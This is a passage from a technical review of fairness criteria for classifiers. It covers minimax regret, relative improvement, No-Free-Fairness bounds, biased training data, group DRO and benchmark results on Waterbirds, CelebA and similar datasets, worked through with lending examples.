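Group B's best risk is 0.28 and group A's is 0.06, so prediction can lower group B's risk by at most 0.12 and group A's by at most 0.24. Maximin improvement, which doesn't use the best risks, selects classifier 6. This classifier gives group B almost all of its possible gain but group A only half. Minimax regret favours group A, whose possible gain is larger. Relative improvement comes closest to giving both groups the same share of their possible gains.

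Han and colleagues justify this last rule by treating the groups as parties who bargain over a shared model and get the baseline if they fail to agree. In 1975 the economists Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed that each party should receive the same fraction of its largest possible gain. For two parties, this is the only solution that is efficient, treats the parties alike, does not change when one party's losses are measured in different units, and never makes a party worse off when new options appear that leave the other party's best result unchanged. Han and colleagues do not claim that their rule is always preferable. Someone who doesn't need the result to be independent of units might reasonably choose plain improvement.

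Maximizing the smallest relative improvement also never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is an available classifier. The baseline scores zero for every group, so the highest achievable minimum score can't be negative. Plain improvement has the same guarantee, but regret doesn't.

Han and colleagues looked for such differences in the 2018 American Community Survey, using linear models to predict the income of full-time workers. They made 400 comparisons, each using one state, one feature and one way of dividing workers into two groups. In 27% of the comparisons, the two groups' possible gains were within about 25% of each other, and in 26% they differed by more than a factor of two.

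In North Dakota, using age as a predictor could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. Relative improvement gave both groups 57%. These percentages make minimax regret look worse than it was because white workers had little to gain. If the possible gains were 100 units for non-white workers and 10 for white workers, switching from minimax regret to relative improvement would mean that white workers gain about 13 units and non-white workers lose 25. A lender should prefer relative improvement only if it cares more about each group's share of its possible gain than about the size of the errors.

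None of the replacements removes the original difficulty entirely, because each still depends only on the worst-placed group. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which minimax regret does badly. Classifier A has a risk of 0.5 in the first population and 0.9 in the second. Classifier B has a risk slightly above 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Classifier C is perfect for the first and always wrong about the second. Minimax regret chooses A, which spares the first population a negligible increase in risk compared with B but raises the second population's risk by 0.5. Minimax risk chooses B, which is more sensible in this case. A lender worried about such trade-offs could instead set a ceiling on group risks slightly above the minimum, as Diana and colleagues allow.

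*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) compared risk and regret when the future population is uncertain, without dividing it into groups. In some least-squares problems, minimising the worst-case risk led to much more regret than necessary, by factors that depend on the number of dimensions. Minimising the worst-case regret avoided this. When the possible change in the population was very small, both methods achieved the best possible rate.

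### Estimating the best risk from limited data

Regret and relative improvement both assume that a group's best risk is a fair standard for judging how well a classifier serves it. The lender also has to estimate that risk. Han and colleagues did this by fitting a separate model to each group. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, describe a similar procedure:

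1. Train a separate model for each group.
2. Measure each model's risk on new examples from its group.
3. Train the shared model in a game like that of Diana and colleagues, but subtract these estimates from the group risks.

They also developed a version that trains the separate models and the shared model together, so the lender can take a usable model at any point without fixing the number of rounds in advance. They proved that the estimation errors shrink quickly enough for the method to approach the minimax-regret solution at nearly the best possible rate.

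These errors can work against a small group. A separate model trained on few examples will usually be worse than the best available one, so its risk overstates best(B) and makes group B's regret look too small. The lender might conclude that it serves group B almost as well as possible when it has too little data to tell. The lender can also underestimate the best risk if it measures large networks on their own training data, where every group's best risk may appear to be near zero. Regret is then almost the same as risk, so the lender is in effect applying the ordinary minimax rule.

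Another problem with relative improvement is that it divides by the possible gain. Han and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee weakens in inverse proportion to the smallest possible gain of any group, so it is weakest when prediction can hardly help one group. The choice of classifier also depends on the baseline. If approving everyone had a risk of 0.50 in group B instead of 0.40, and nothing else in the table changed, relative improvement would choose classifier 4 instead of classifier 5. Han and colleagues recommend a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and advise against an ordinarily trained model because it already contains a compromise between the groups.

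Even a lender that has decided how to weigh the groups can miss its target because of limited data. Fallah and colleagues studied a planner who chooses a weight for each of two groups and estimates one linear model for both. Estimation always raises the weighted average of the two risks, but it can raise one group's risk while lowering the other's, so the finished model may favour a group the planner did not mean to favour.

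How many records a lender should collect from each group depends on what it already knows about its applicants. Fallah and colleagues show that if it knows every applicant's characteristics but has repayment records for only a few, it should collect more records from groups that have more weight in its objective, noisier outcomes or more variable characteristics. If it also has to learn the applicants' characteristics from the sample, and those characteristics predict repayment very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. The lender chooses a group's share of the sample separately from the group's weight in the objective, so it can collect extra data about group B without giving errors on that group extra weight.

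Fallah and colleagues use a different frontier from Martinez and colleagues because they count a smaller gap between group risks as an advantage in itself. In the example with identical credit files, predicting 50% for everyone is worse for both groups than predicting 60%, but it is still on Fallah and colleagues' frontier because it makes the risks equal.

### The "No-Free-Fairness" theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that some disparity is unavoidable even with good data. The first theorem concerns the ratio

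ratio = risk outside group B / risk in group B

If the ratio is at most 1, then

average risk ≥ ratio × best(B)

where best(B) is group B's risk under the best possible rule. The proof is short. The risk outside group B is the ratio times the risk in group B, and the risk in group B is at least as large as that product. Their average is therefore at least the ratio times group B's risk, which can't be lower than best(B). If the ratio is above 1, the bound is multiplied by the share of people outside group B.

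If 0.28 is the lowest risk possible for group B, as in the table of five classifiers, a lender that insists on equal risks must accept an average risk of at least 0.28, whereas ordinary training achieves 0.124. This is a strong objection to risk parity when one group is much noisier, but not to minimax fairness, which allows the risks to differ.

Than concludes that every decision rule is "either bad or unfair", which is stronger than the theorem supports. If the lowest achievable risk were 0.10 for both groups and one classifier achieved it for both, that classifier would have equal risks and the lowest possible average risk. The theorem also gives no useful bound for demographic parity. Than includes parity by counting every positive decision as a loss, but a rule that refuses everyone then has zero loss, so the lower bound is also zero.

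The second theorem covers problems in which a perfect classifier exists but the learner has only n examples. The proof divides the people outside group B into at least 2n types and assigns each type an outcome at random. The examples reveal the outcomes of at most half the types, and the learner can only guess the rest, so its expected risk outside group B is at least 1/4. The expected ratio of risks is therefore at least 1/4 too. But equal risks give a ratio of 1, so this bound does not prove that the groups must be treated unequally.

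Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The second theorem replaces any risk in group B below a floor, c, with c, so that the ratio does not grow without limit as group B's risk approaches zero. The worst-case average risk is then at least c/4 times the share of people outside group B. If c falls slowly as the sample grows, so does this bound. However, c is part of the measurement and does not affect how the learner trains. The bound holds for every c up to 1, so the worst-case risk stays high with any amount of data, even without a fairness requirement. The theorem shows the familiar result that learning is impossible without some assumptions about the problem, but it does not show that fairness makes learning harder.

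Than prefers ratios to differences because a fixed difference matters more when risks are low. Risks of 51% and 50% differ by one point, as do risks of 2% and 1%, but the first pair has a ratio of 1.02 and the second a ratio of 2. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If group B's error rate falls from 20% to 8% and group A's from 10% to 2%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 but the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. A lender that judged itself by the ratio would count this as a setback, although both groups are better off.

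Ratios also depend on whether the lender counts errors or correct predictions. Error rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2, but the corresponding accuracies, 98% and 99%, have a ratio of 0.99. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. Than cites the American four-fifths rule in support of ratios, but that rule compares selection rates, so it gives little guidance on which ratio of risks would be acceptable.

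### When better data can reduce the noise

Defenders of the minimax rule can reply that a group's noise is usually not fixed but depends on the features the lender has. Suppose everyone in group B has the same credit file and 60% of them repay, so the Brier noise is 0.24. If records of rent payments split the group into one half with a 90% chance of repaying and another with a 30% chance, the noise would fall to 0.15. Without those records, predicting 60% for everyone in group B gives zero regret, so a lender that monitors only regret has no reason to look for them. The raw risk of 0.24 at least shows that the lender's predictions about group B are poor.

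Evidence from lending gives this reply some support. Fallah and colleagues cite research showing that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. Than's third theorem is also relevant. It gives the same bound as the first, but replaces the lowest risk that any rule could achieve with the lowest that the lender's type of model can achieve. A richer model or better features may lower that risk, and Than recommends both, along with more data on the groups that the model serves badly.

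The survey results of Han and colleagues suggest that using more features often makes the groups' possible gains from prediction more equal. In California, marital status alone could reduce the error 1.90 times as much for men as for women, but with four features the ratio was 1.22. In Hawaii, the ratio for white and non-white workers fell from 3.48 with age alone to 1.71 with all four features. In North Dakota, however, white workers' possible gain was still only about a third of non-white workers' with all four. These figures measure possible gains from prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about noise.

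The reply is a good reason to report raw group risks and to investigate high ones. It is a weaker reason to deploy classifier 2 in the first example, because the extra mistakes about group A would not produce new information about group B. Some noise will remain whatever data the lender buys, since an applicant may lose a job for unforeseeable reasons. Wrong labels can also make a group look noisy, and better features would not correct them.

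### Groups that nobody has named

If the lender has no record of group membership, it can instead try to protect every subgroup above a certain size. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) proved in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that the lender then needs to consider only two groups, the people with the highest losses and everyone else, because considering more groups of the permitted size gives the same worst-group risk.

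For a given classifier, the worst subgroup containing 20% of the population is the 20% of people with the largest losses. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, note that the average loss of these people is an upper limit on the risk of any group at least that large. The limit can be much higher than a group's actual risk. In the first lending table, the classifier misclassified 144 of 1,000 applicants. The 200 applicants with the largest losses include all 144, so their error rate is 72%, compared with 20% for group B.

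The lender has to choose the minimum size without knowing who belongs to which group. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it from a survey that protects privacy. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer according to the second toss. Nobody can infer a person's group from one answer, but if 35% of people say they belong to the group, its true share is about 2 × 35% − 50% = 20%.

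Noise is an even greater problem when the groups aren't specified in advance. Martinez and colleagues proved that, for the Brier score and cross-entropy, the classifier becomes useless if the minimum size of a protected subgroup is too small. For yes-or-no outcomes, the critical size is twice the lowest possible error rate. Below that size, an adversary can form a subgroup by taking everyone whose outcome was the less likely one for their credit file and matching each with someone who had the same file but the more likely outcome. Credit files don't help predict repayment within this subgroup, so the lender can do no better than predict 50% for everyone. If the lowest possible error rate were 14.4%, the critical size would be 28.8%. A lender that tried to protect every subgroup as large as group B, which makes up 20% of applicants, would then have to predict 50% for every applicant.

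Above the critical size, Martinez and colleagues add an efficiency requirement to serve the rest of the population as well as possible. On the Adult census data, their method matched the worst-group risk of an earlier method without this requirement, while giving the rest of the population lower risks, especially when the protected subgroup was small. But a method that concentrates on the largest losses also concentrates on outliers, and Li and colleagues developed a version that tries to detect and remove them.

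The people with the largest losses may not resemble any group that the law or the public would recognise. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) reports that, in tests on census employment data, the worst-served subgroup had nearly the same demographic mix as the whole population, especially when the minimum subgroup size was large. Protecting such a subgroup limits how badly the classifier can treat any large group, but it does not direct extra help to a particular minority.

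## Datasets with missing examples

A lender's records rarely contain every kind of applicant in the right proportions. They may include too few people from group B, or they may lack particular members of it, such as those who would have repaid. Minimax fairness works well if only the group sizes are wrong, because it doesn't depend on them. But if the missing examples make group B look less likely to repay than it is, the minimax rule can seriously harm that group, and demographic parity may harm it less.

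### Too few people from one group

Maity and colleagues study the simpler problem, in which only the groups' shares are wrong. They assume that the people in the data are typical of their groups, so a classifier has the same risk for each group in the data as in the population. They describe every classifier by its risk profile, the list of group risks called a risk vector earlier. They then ask whether enforcing risk parity during training lowers the overall risk in the population the classifier will serve.

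Suppose ordinary training gives a risk of 0.10 for group A and 0.30 for group B, and the best classifier with equal risks has a risk of 0.22 for both. If group A makes up a share q of the population, the overall risks are

ordinary training: 0.10q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 − 0.20q

risk parity: 0.22

Their Theorem 3.2 gives the share at which the two are equal:

q = (ordinary risk in B − parity risk) / (ordinary risk in B − ordinary risk in A) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%

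Parity reduces overall accuracy if group A makes up more than 40% of the population and improves it if group A makes up less. When group A's share is 80%, ordinary training has an overall risk of 0.14, compared with 0.22 under parity. When the share is 30%, ordinary training's overall risk is 0.24, and parity's is still 0.22. Parity lowers group B's risk by 0.08 and raises group A's by 0.12 whatever the shares are, so a lender that cares mainly about group B might choose it even where it reduces overall accuracy.

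In this example, parity improves overall accuracy only if group A makes up most of the data but a minority of the population. If the risk under parity were lower, milder under-sampling would be enough. With a parity risk of 0.16, parity would improve accuracy whenever group A made up less than 70% of the population. A lender whose records are 90% group A but whose applicants are only 60% group A would then reduce its overall risk from 0.18 to 0.16 by imposing parity.

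A lender that doesn't know the true group shares can compare the worst-group risks, which are 0.30 under ordinary training and 0.22 under parity. Overall risk is an average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the worst-group risk, whatever the shares are. Minimising the worst-group risk therefore protects the lender against any error in the shares, which is a reason to use the minimax rule even if the lender cares only about accuracy.

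Risk parity can also recover the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly if that classifier has equal group risks, however badly the data misstate the group shares. When a classifier's group risks are equal, its overall risk is the same whatever the shares, so changing the shares cannot change which equal-risk classifier is best. But by Lemma 3.1 of Martinez and colleagues, the minimax rule also recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier in this case, and it avoids levelling down when the best classifier has unequal risks.

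Maity and colleagues extend their result to risks measured separately for people with positive and negative outcomes, which with 0/1 loss amounts to equalized odds. The result then holds however wrong group B's shares of the repayers and of the defaulters are in the data, provided the overall proportion of repayers is right. Without a condition of this kind, training under the constraint can give a worse result than ordinary training even when the best classifier satisfies the criterion, as Maity and colleagues show with a constructed example.

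The experiments applied an equalized odds constraint to logistic regression. In simulations, two groups were equally common in the population, but one group's share of the training data ranged from 2% to 50%. Over 100 runs, the constrained classifier's accuracy on the true population hardly changed. A comparison classifier with only a loose constraint did worse whenever the training data were unbalanced. When the underrepresented group made up 2% of the training data, the comparison classifier misclassified all of that group's negative cases, which were a quarter of the population.

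The gains were smaller on the COMPAS records. Maity and colleagues trained the classifiers on the original data and tested them on held-out records. When the test records were resampled so that four groups, defined by sex and race, were equally common, the constrained classifier was right in 65.2% of cases and the comparison classifier in 63.4%. On test records with the original make-up, the figures were 66.0% and 66.8%, respectively. The Adult census data showed the same pattern. Because the balanced test set represents a hypothetical population, these results do not show that the constraint would have improved predictions about the defendants a real court sees.

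All of the theory above assumes unlimited data. In practice, a small group also makes fairness harder to measure. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a bound on how far a classifier's demographic parity gap in a sample can differ from the gap in the population. The bound depends on

1 / (number in group A + 2) + 1 / (number in group B + 2)

This quantity is about five times as large for groups of 950 and 50 people as for two groups of 500. A lender with few records from group B could satisfy parity in its data but be far from it among new applicants. Estimates of group B's risk, which the minimax rule uses, are also less precise.

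### When one group's repayers are missing

Blum and Stangl study a more damaging gap, in which positive cases from group B are missing more often than negative ones. Their model has three parts:

1. Each group has its own best rule, and both rules approve the same share of their group. We can picture each rule as a line, with the applicants it approves above the line and those it refuses below.
2. Each applicant's true outcome agrees with the rule with probability 1 − η and disagrees with probability η, the noise, which is below one half. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore has an error rate of η in both groups.
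3. Each of group B's positive cases stays in the data with probability β. Everyone else stays in.

The groups therefore have the same base rate. In the true population, the Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and risk parity, so none of these criteria conflicts with accuracy. But the lender has to check them on the biased data. Blum and Stangl ask which criteria still lead the lender to the Bayes-optimal classifier, given unlimited data.

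Suppose there are 7,200 applicants, 5,400 in group A and 1,800 in group B, with half of each group above its line. Both base rates are one half. In the first case, there is no noise and half of group B's repayers are missing from the data, which leaves 450 repayers and 900 defaulters in that group. Everyone above the line still repays and everyone below it still defaults, so the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no mistakes in the biased data, and both ordinary training and minimax training find it.

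Demographic parity rules out the Bayes-optimal classifier, which approves half of group A in the data but only 450 of the 1,350 people in group B, or one third. To equalize the rates, the lender could lower group A's or raise group B's. Raising group B's adds fewer errors because the data contain four times as many people from group A, so the lender approves all 450 repayers in group B and 225 of the 900 defaulters, for a total of 675 people. Among the actual applicants in group B, it would approve all 900 repayers and a quarter of the defaulters, an error rate of 12.5%. It would also select 62.5% of group B and 50% of group A, so enforcing parity on the biased data creates a disparity in the population where there was none.

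Now let the noise be 1/3, and let only a third of group B's repayers remain:

| Group B | Would repay | Would default | Repayers left in the data | Repayment rate in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 600 | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| Below the line | 300 | 600 | 100 | 14% |

On each side of the line, most people from group B in the data default, so ordinary training refuses everyone in the group. Half of group B would in fact repay, so the true error rate from refusing everyone is 50%. But refusing everyone looks better than the Bayes-optimal rule in the data, because it makes 300 mistakes about the 1,200 people from group B, a measured risk of 1/4, while the Bayes-optimal rule makes 400, a measured risk of 1/3.

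The minimax Pareto rule leads to the same mistake. Group A's risk cannot fall below 1/3, so the worst-group risk is 1/3 whether the lender refuses all of group B or uses the Bayes-optimal rule. The two therefore tie under a plain minimax rule. The efficiency requirement is intended to prevent unnecessary harm, but here it selects the more harmful classifier, which refuses all of group B, because that lowers group B's measured risk without affecting group A.

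Demographic parity prevents the lender from refusing everyone in group B unless it also refuses everyone in group A. Lowering group A's selection rate by one percentage point would add 18 mistakes in the data, while raising group B's by one point adds at most 9. The lender therefore keeps approving half of group A and approves 600 of the 1,200 people in group B: all 500 above the line and one in seven of those below it. Group B's true error rate is 33% above the line, 38% below it, and about 36% overall.

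Equal opportunity does better still. Repayers are missing at random, so two thirds of those who remain are above the line, just as in the full population. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore has a true positive rate of two thirds in both groups, even in the biased data. If the lender refused all of group B, that group's true positive rate would fall to zero, and equal opportunity would require the lender to refuse all of group A too. That would avoid 100 measured mistakes about group B but add 900 about group A, so the lender keeps the Bayes-optimal classifier, and group B's error rate is 33%.

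| True error rate in group B | No noise, half of repayers missing | Noise of 1/3, two thirds of repayers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 50% |
| Minimax Pareto | 0% | 50% |
| Demographic parity | 12.5% | 36% |
| Equal opportunity | 0% | 33% |

The ranking of parity and minimax reverses when group B's repayers become a minority above the line in the data. Repayers remain the majority there if

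(1 − η)β > η

With no noise, this holds however many repayers are missing. With noise of 1/3, it holds only if more than half of them remain. If three quarters remain, the minimax rule still recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier, and parity gives group B an error rate of 34%. If only a tenth remain, group B's error rate is 50% under the minimax rule and 37% under parity. As more repayers go missing, the error rate rises gradually under parity but jumps under the minimax rule once half are gone.

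Equal opportunity can fail too, but under a less demanding condition. If r is group B's share of the population, it recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

The first term represents the mistakes that refusing everyone would add in group A, and the second represents the change in group B's measured mistakes. In the example they are 1/4 and −1/36, in the same proportion as the 900 mistakes added and the 100 saved. If group B makes up less than half of the population and the noise is below 1/3, the condition holds no matter how few repayers remain. If the condition fails, the lender refuses everyone in both groups. Equalized odds succeeds under the same condition. Blum and Stangl also consider wrong labels, and *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) examines when demographic parity can lead to recovery.

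How closely the constrained model matches the Bayes-optimal classifier depends on the amount of training data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) simulated Blum and Stangl's model with an equalized odds constraint, 40% noise and a group B that made up a fifth of the population. With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the Bayes-optimal classifier on 84% of test cases, on average. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positive cases missing, agreement within group B was about 64%. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better than the constrained one if no more than a fifth of the positive cases were missing.

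The model had only seven parameters, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that more complex models usually need more data. But 40% noise makes any rule hard to learn, so a lender with more predictable applicants might need less. Extra data did not help when the base rates differed. Even with 30,000 examples, the constrained model moved further from the Bayes-optimal classifier as the difference grew, because that classifier no longer satisfied equalized odds.

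### Reweighting the data

If the lender knows who is missing, it can correct the data by counting each of group B's remaining repayers 1/β times. In the example with noise, each would count three times. Group B would again have 600 repayers and 300 defaulters above the line, and 300 repayers and 600 defaulters below it. Ordinary training would then find the Bayes-optimal classifier. The minimax rule would also find it, because the reweighted risk of refusing all of group B is 1/2, its true value. Demographic parity would no longer conflict with the best classifier, since the reweighted selection rates are equal.

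The difficulty is finding β, which Blum and Stangl infer from group A by assuming that the two groups have the same true base rate. In the example, group A has one repayer for every defaulter, while the data for group B have one repayer for every three defaulters. If the true ratios are the same, a third of group B's repayers must remain in the data. The lender also has to know that repayers are missing at random. If most of the missing repayers had weak credit files, a single weight for the whole group would overweight those with strong files.

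The same records could also arise if nobody is missing and only 25% of group B would repay. Refusing all of group B would then be the most accurate choice, with a true error rate of 25%. With reweighting or equal opportunity, the lender would approve the 500 people above the line, 300 of whom would default, and group B's error rate would be 33%. Under demographic parity it would be 39%. The minimax rule, which was the worst option when people were missing, would therefore be the best one here, even though the data are the same.

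The lender cannot determine from those records which explanation is right. It can apply equal opportunity without knowing β, but it must still assume that the best rules have equal true positive rates. The lender could learn more by approving a random sample of applicants from group B and recording who repays, although some of those loans would probably lose money.

### Rare combinations of outcome and attribute

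The minimax rule can avoid the failure in the example with noise if the lender divides each group by outcome, as Martinez and colleagues did with hospital patients. Losing repayers at random changes their number but not the share of them that a classifier refuses. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore has a risk of 1/3 for repayers and for defaulters in both groups, even in the biased data. No classifier can lower the risk for repayers without approving more defaulters, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is the minimax classifier for these four groups.

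This exact recovery depends on each rule approving half of its group. If the rules approved only 30%, the Bayes-optimal classifier would misclassify repayers more often than defaulters. The minimax rule would then choose a different, less accurate classifier, although missing repayers would still not affect its choice.

Researchers on image recognition also define groups by outcome, for a related reason. Cows usually appear on grass and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) calls this a spurious correlation, in which a feature occurs with the label but doesn't cause it. Relying on such a feature lowers the average loss because it works for most training examples, and neural networks often learn it first because it is simpler. The model then fails on rare combinations, such as camels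 on grass.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that called every bird on land a landbird would get all 56 wrong, but if the groups were the two backgrounds, its error on the land group would be only 1.6%. With four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, its worst-group error would be 100%.

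Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the worst-group loss. It updates the group weights by the same exponential rule as the game of Diana and colleagues. At each step, it picks a group at random, draws an example from it, and slightly adjusts the weights and the model, whereas the game retrains the model every round.

Group DRO takes about as long as ordinary training. But the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, the problem that Zietlow and colleagues describe, so the group weights had little effect on performance on new examples. In a test of recognising hair colour in CelebA photographs, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large parameter values much more strongly, so that the networks could no longer memorise the rare examples. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO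 but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, which preserved average accuracy by misclassifying more of the rare group.

Another improvement was to add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This gives more weight to small groups, whose training loss is more likely to understate their loss on new examples. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

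Sagawa and colleagues also tuned group DRO and a method that samples every group equally often, then compared the two. The third dataset in their comparison, MultiNLI, is used to train models to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Words such as "never" often appear when the sentences contradict each other.

| Worst-group accuracy | Smallest group in training data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
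|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved most of the gain. It failed on MultiNLI because the model fitted the rare group very closely and did worse on the others. Average accuracy under group DRO was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than under ordinary training. The gains in worst-group accuracy are much larger than those Martinez and colleagues found on the Adult data, and come from tasks where the correct answer can be determined from almost every example. A model that uses the bird itself can classify it correctly on any background, so improving accuracy on one of the four groups hardly reduces it on the others.

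### Parity penalties on unbalanced data

Demographic parity has a different effect when a group is rare. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, proved that if the outcome is perfectly predictable and one group makes up more than half of the data, the most accurate classifier under exact parity selects every group at the majority's base rate. The earlier example, in which a lender with perfect predictions approved 60% of both groups because group A was larger, is a special case of this result.

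Under-sampling can therefore determine which group's base rate becomes the selection rate for both groups. Suppose group B makes up 60% of the applicants and has a base rate of 30%, while group A has a base rate of 60%. If the data reflected the groups' true shares, a lender enforcing parity would select 30% of each group and be wrong about 12% of all applicants. If the data included so few people from group B that group A appeared to be the majority, the lender would select 60% of each group and be wrong about 18%. The minimax classifier would make no mistakes in either case.

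If the lender allows a small violation of parity, ε, every group's selection rate still lies within

(1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε

of the majority's base rate, where the majority's share of the data is 1/2 + δ. With two groups, ε is twice the gap in selection rates. A one-point gap and an 80% majority therefore put every selection rate within 2.7 points of the majority's base rate. With a 55% majority the limit is 11 points. Lei and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that are not perfectly predictable, but this needs an assumption about the features that they could not check on their datasets.

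The experiments showed the expected pattern. The COMPAS data were sampled so that 80% of the defendants were non-white. A neural network without a parity penalty predicted that 54% of non-white and 25% of white defendants would reoffend. With the penalty, the figures were 54% and 51%. Almost all of the change was in the rate for the smaller group, for whom a positive prediction is harmful, while overall accuracy fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. In the Adult data, sampled to be 80% male, the penalty raised the share of women predicted to have a high income from 8% to 23%, while the share of men stayed at about 25%.

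In the CelebA experiment, the task was to predict whether a person was male or female, and blond people made up 80% of the sample. A model trained for parity between hair colours labelled 98.8% of the non-blond people as female, so it must have been wrong about nearly all non-blond men. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as before, so an auditor who looked only at that and the parity gap would have missed these errors.

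Lei and colleagues propose combining the parity penalty with a minimax step, which minimises the worst loss over a range of group shares around those in the data. On COMPAS, this moved the predicted reoffending rate to about 38% in both groups, between the two original rates, and lowered accuracy by less than one further point.

They also simulated four organisations that train a shared model on the Adult dataset without pooling their records. Women made up 80% of the first organisation's data and 20% of the others'. With a parity penalty, the shared model classified 74.8% of the first organisation's cases correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model that the organisation trained alone with the same penalty, so it would have had good reason to leave the project. The combined method raised the shared model's figure to 79.3%.

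### Waterbirds and real fairness datasets

Success on Waterbirds may be a poor predictor of performance on data about people. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives on Waterbirds and six datasets of faces, people or skin conditions. They tuned every method, including ordinary training, on every dataset. Earlier comparisons had often tuned ordinary training poorly.

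The next table gives results for the worst-served group. For the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, the figure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The other figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.2% | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| CelebA (wavy hair) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
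| UTKFace (sex) | 91.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| FairFace (ethnicity) | 66.3% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Facet (visible face) | 64.3% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| HAM10000 (malignant) | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.5% |
| Fitz17k (malignant) | 88.4% | 90.1% | 90.5% |

The largest improvement was on Waterbirds. The best method gained more than four points on Facet, but about two points or less on each of the other five datasets. Choosing the best of 13 methods after seeing the results also overstates these gains. Tan and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations may be easier to remove than disparities between social groups, and advise against relying on Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

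Group DRO did better than ordinary training for the worst-served group on only two of the seven datasets, and on the other five it was worse for both groups. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues grouped the Waterbirds images by background alone, so each figure mixes birds that are common on that background with birds that are rare on it. Their equalized odds score, which is 100 when error rates for each type of bird are the same on both backgrounds, was 66.5 for ordinary training and 67.3 for group DRO. It was 97.8 for a method that retrains the last layer of the network on a small dataset without the spurious correlation.

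Penalising disparities directly had mixed effects. On CelebA, one such method raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93 out of 100, but worst-group accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1%. On Fitz17k, where the parity score was already 94, the same method improved both measures. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and does not use group membership, was the most consistent approach. On all seven datasets, it gave both groups results at least about as good as those from ordinary training.

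Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them on these tasks. Qwen2.5-VL 72B reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.3% on Waterbirds, higher than any of the trained vision models, but only 66.0% on the CelebA task. Llama 4 Scout had the highest CelebA result of the four large models in the main comparison, at 80.5%, which was still below ordinary training. On UTKFace, all four did better than ordinary training.

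Within most families, larger models were more accurate on average but not always fairer. Between the 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, average worst-group accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, but the gap between groups widened from 10.1 to 11.1 points. Switching families changed the gap more than increasing the model's size. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

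## Datasets with wrong labels

Unlike datasets with missing examples, datasets with wrong labels contain the right mix of people but misstate their outcomes. Wrong labels affect demographic parity less than minimax fairness, because selection rates don't depend on recorded outcomes. Group risks are calculated from those outcomes, so a minimax classifier learns any prejudice that has shaped them.

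### Repayers recorded as defaulters

In Blum and Stangl's model of label bias, each positive case in group B has probability v of being labeled negative, and all other labels are correct.

Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants, 6,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Half of each group would repay, and the credit files separate repayers from defaulters perfectly. The records for group A are accurate, but those for group B list 600 of its 1,000 repayers as defaulters, so v is 60%. The lender is choosing between two rules for group B:

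| Rule for group B | Mistakes according to the records | Measured risk | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the 1,000 repayers | 600 | 30% | 0% |
| Refuse everyone | 400 | 20% | 50% |

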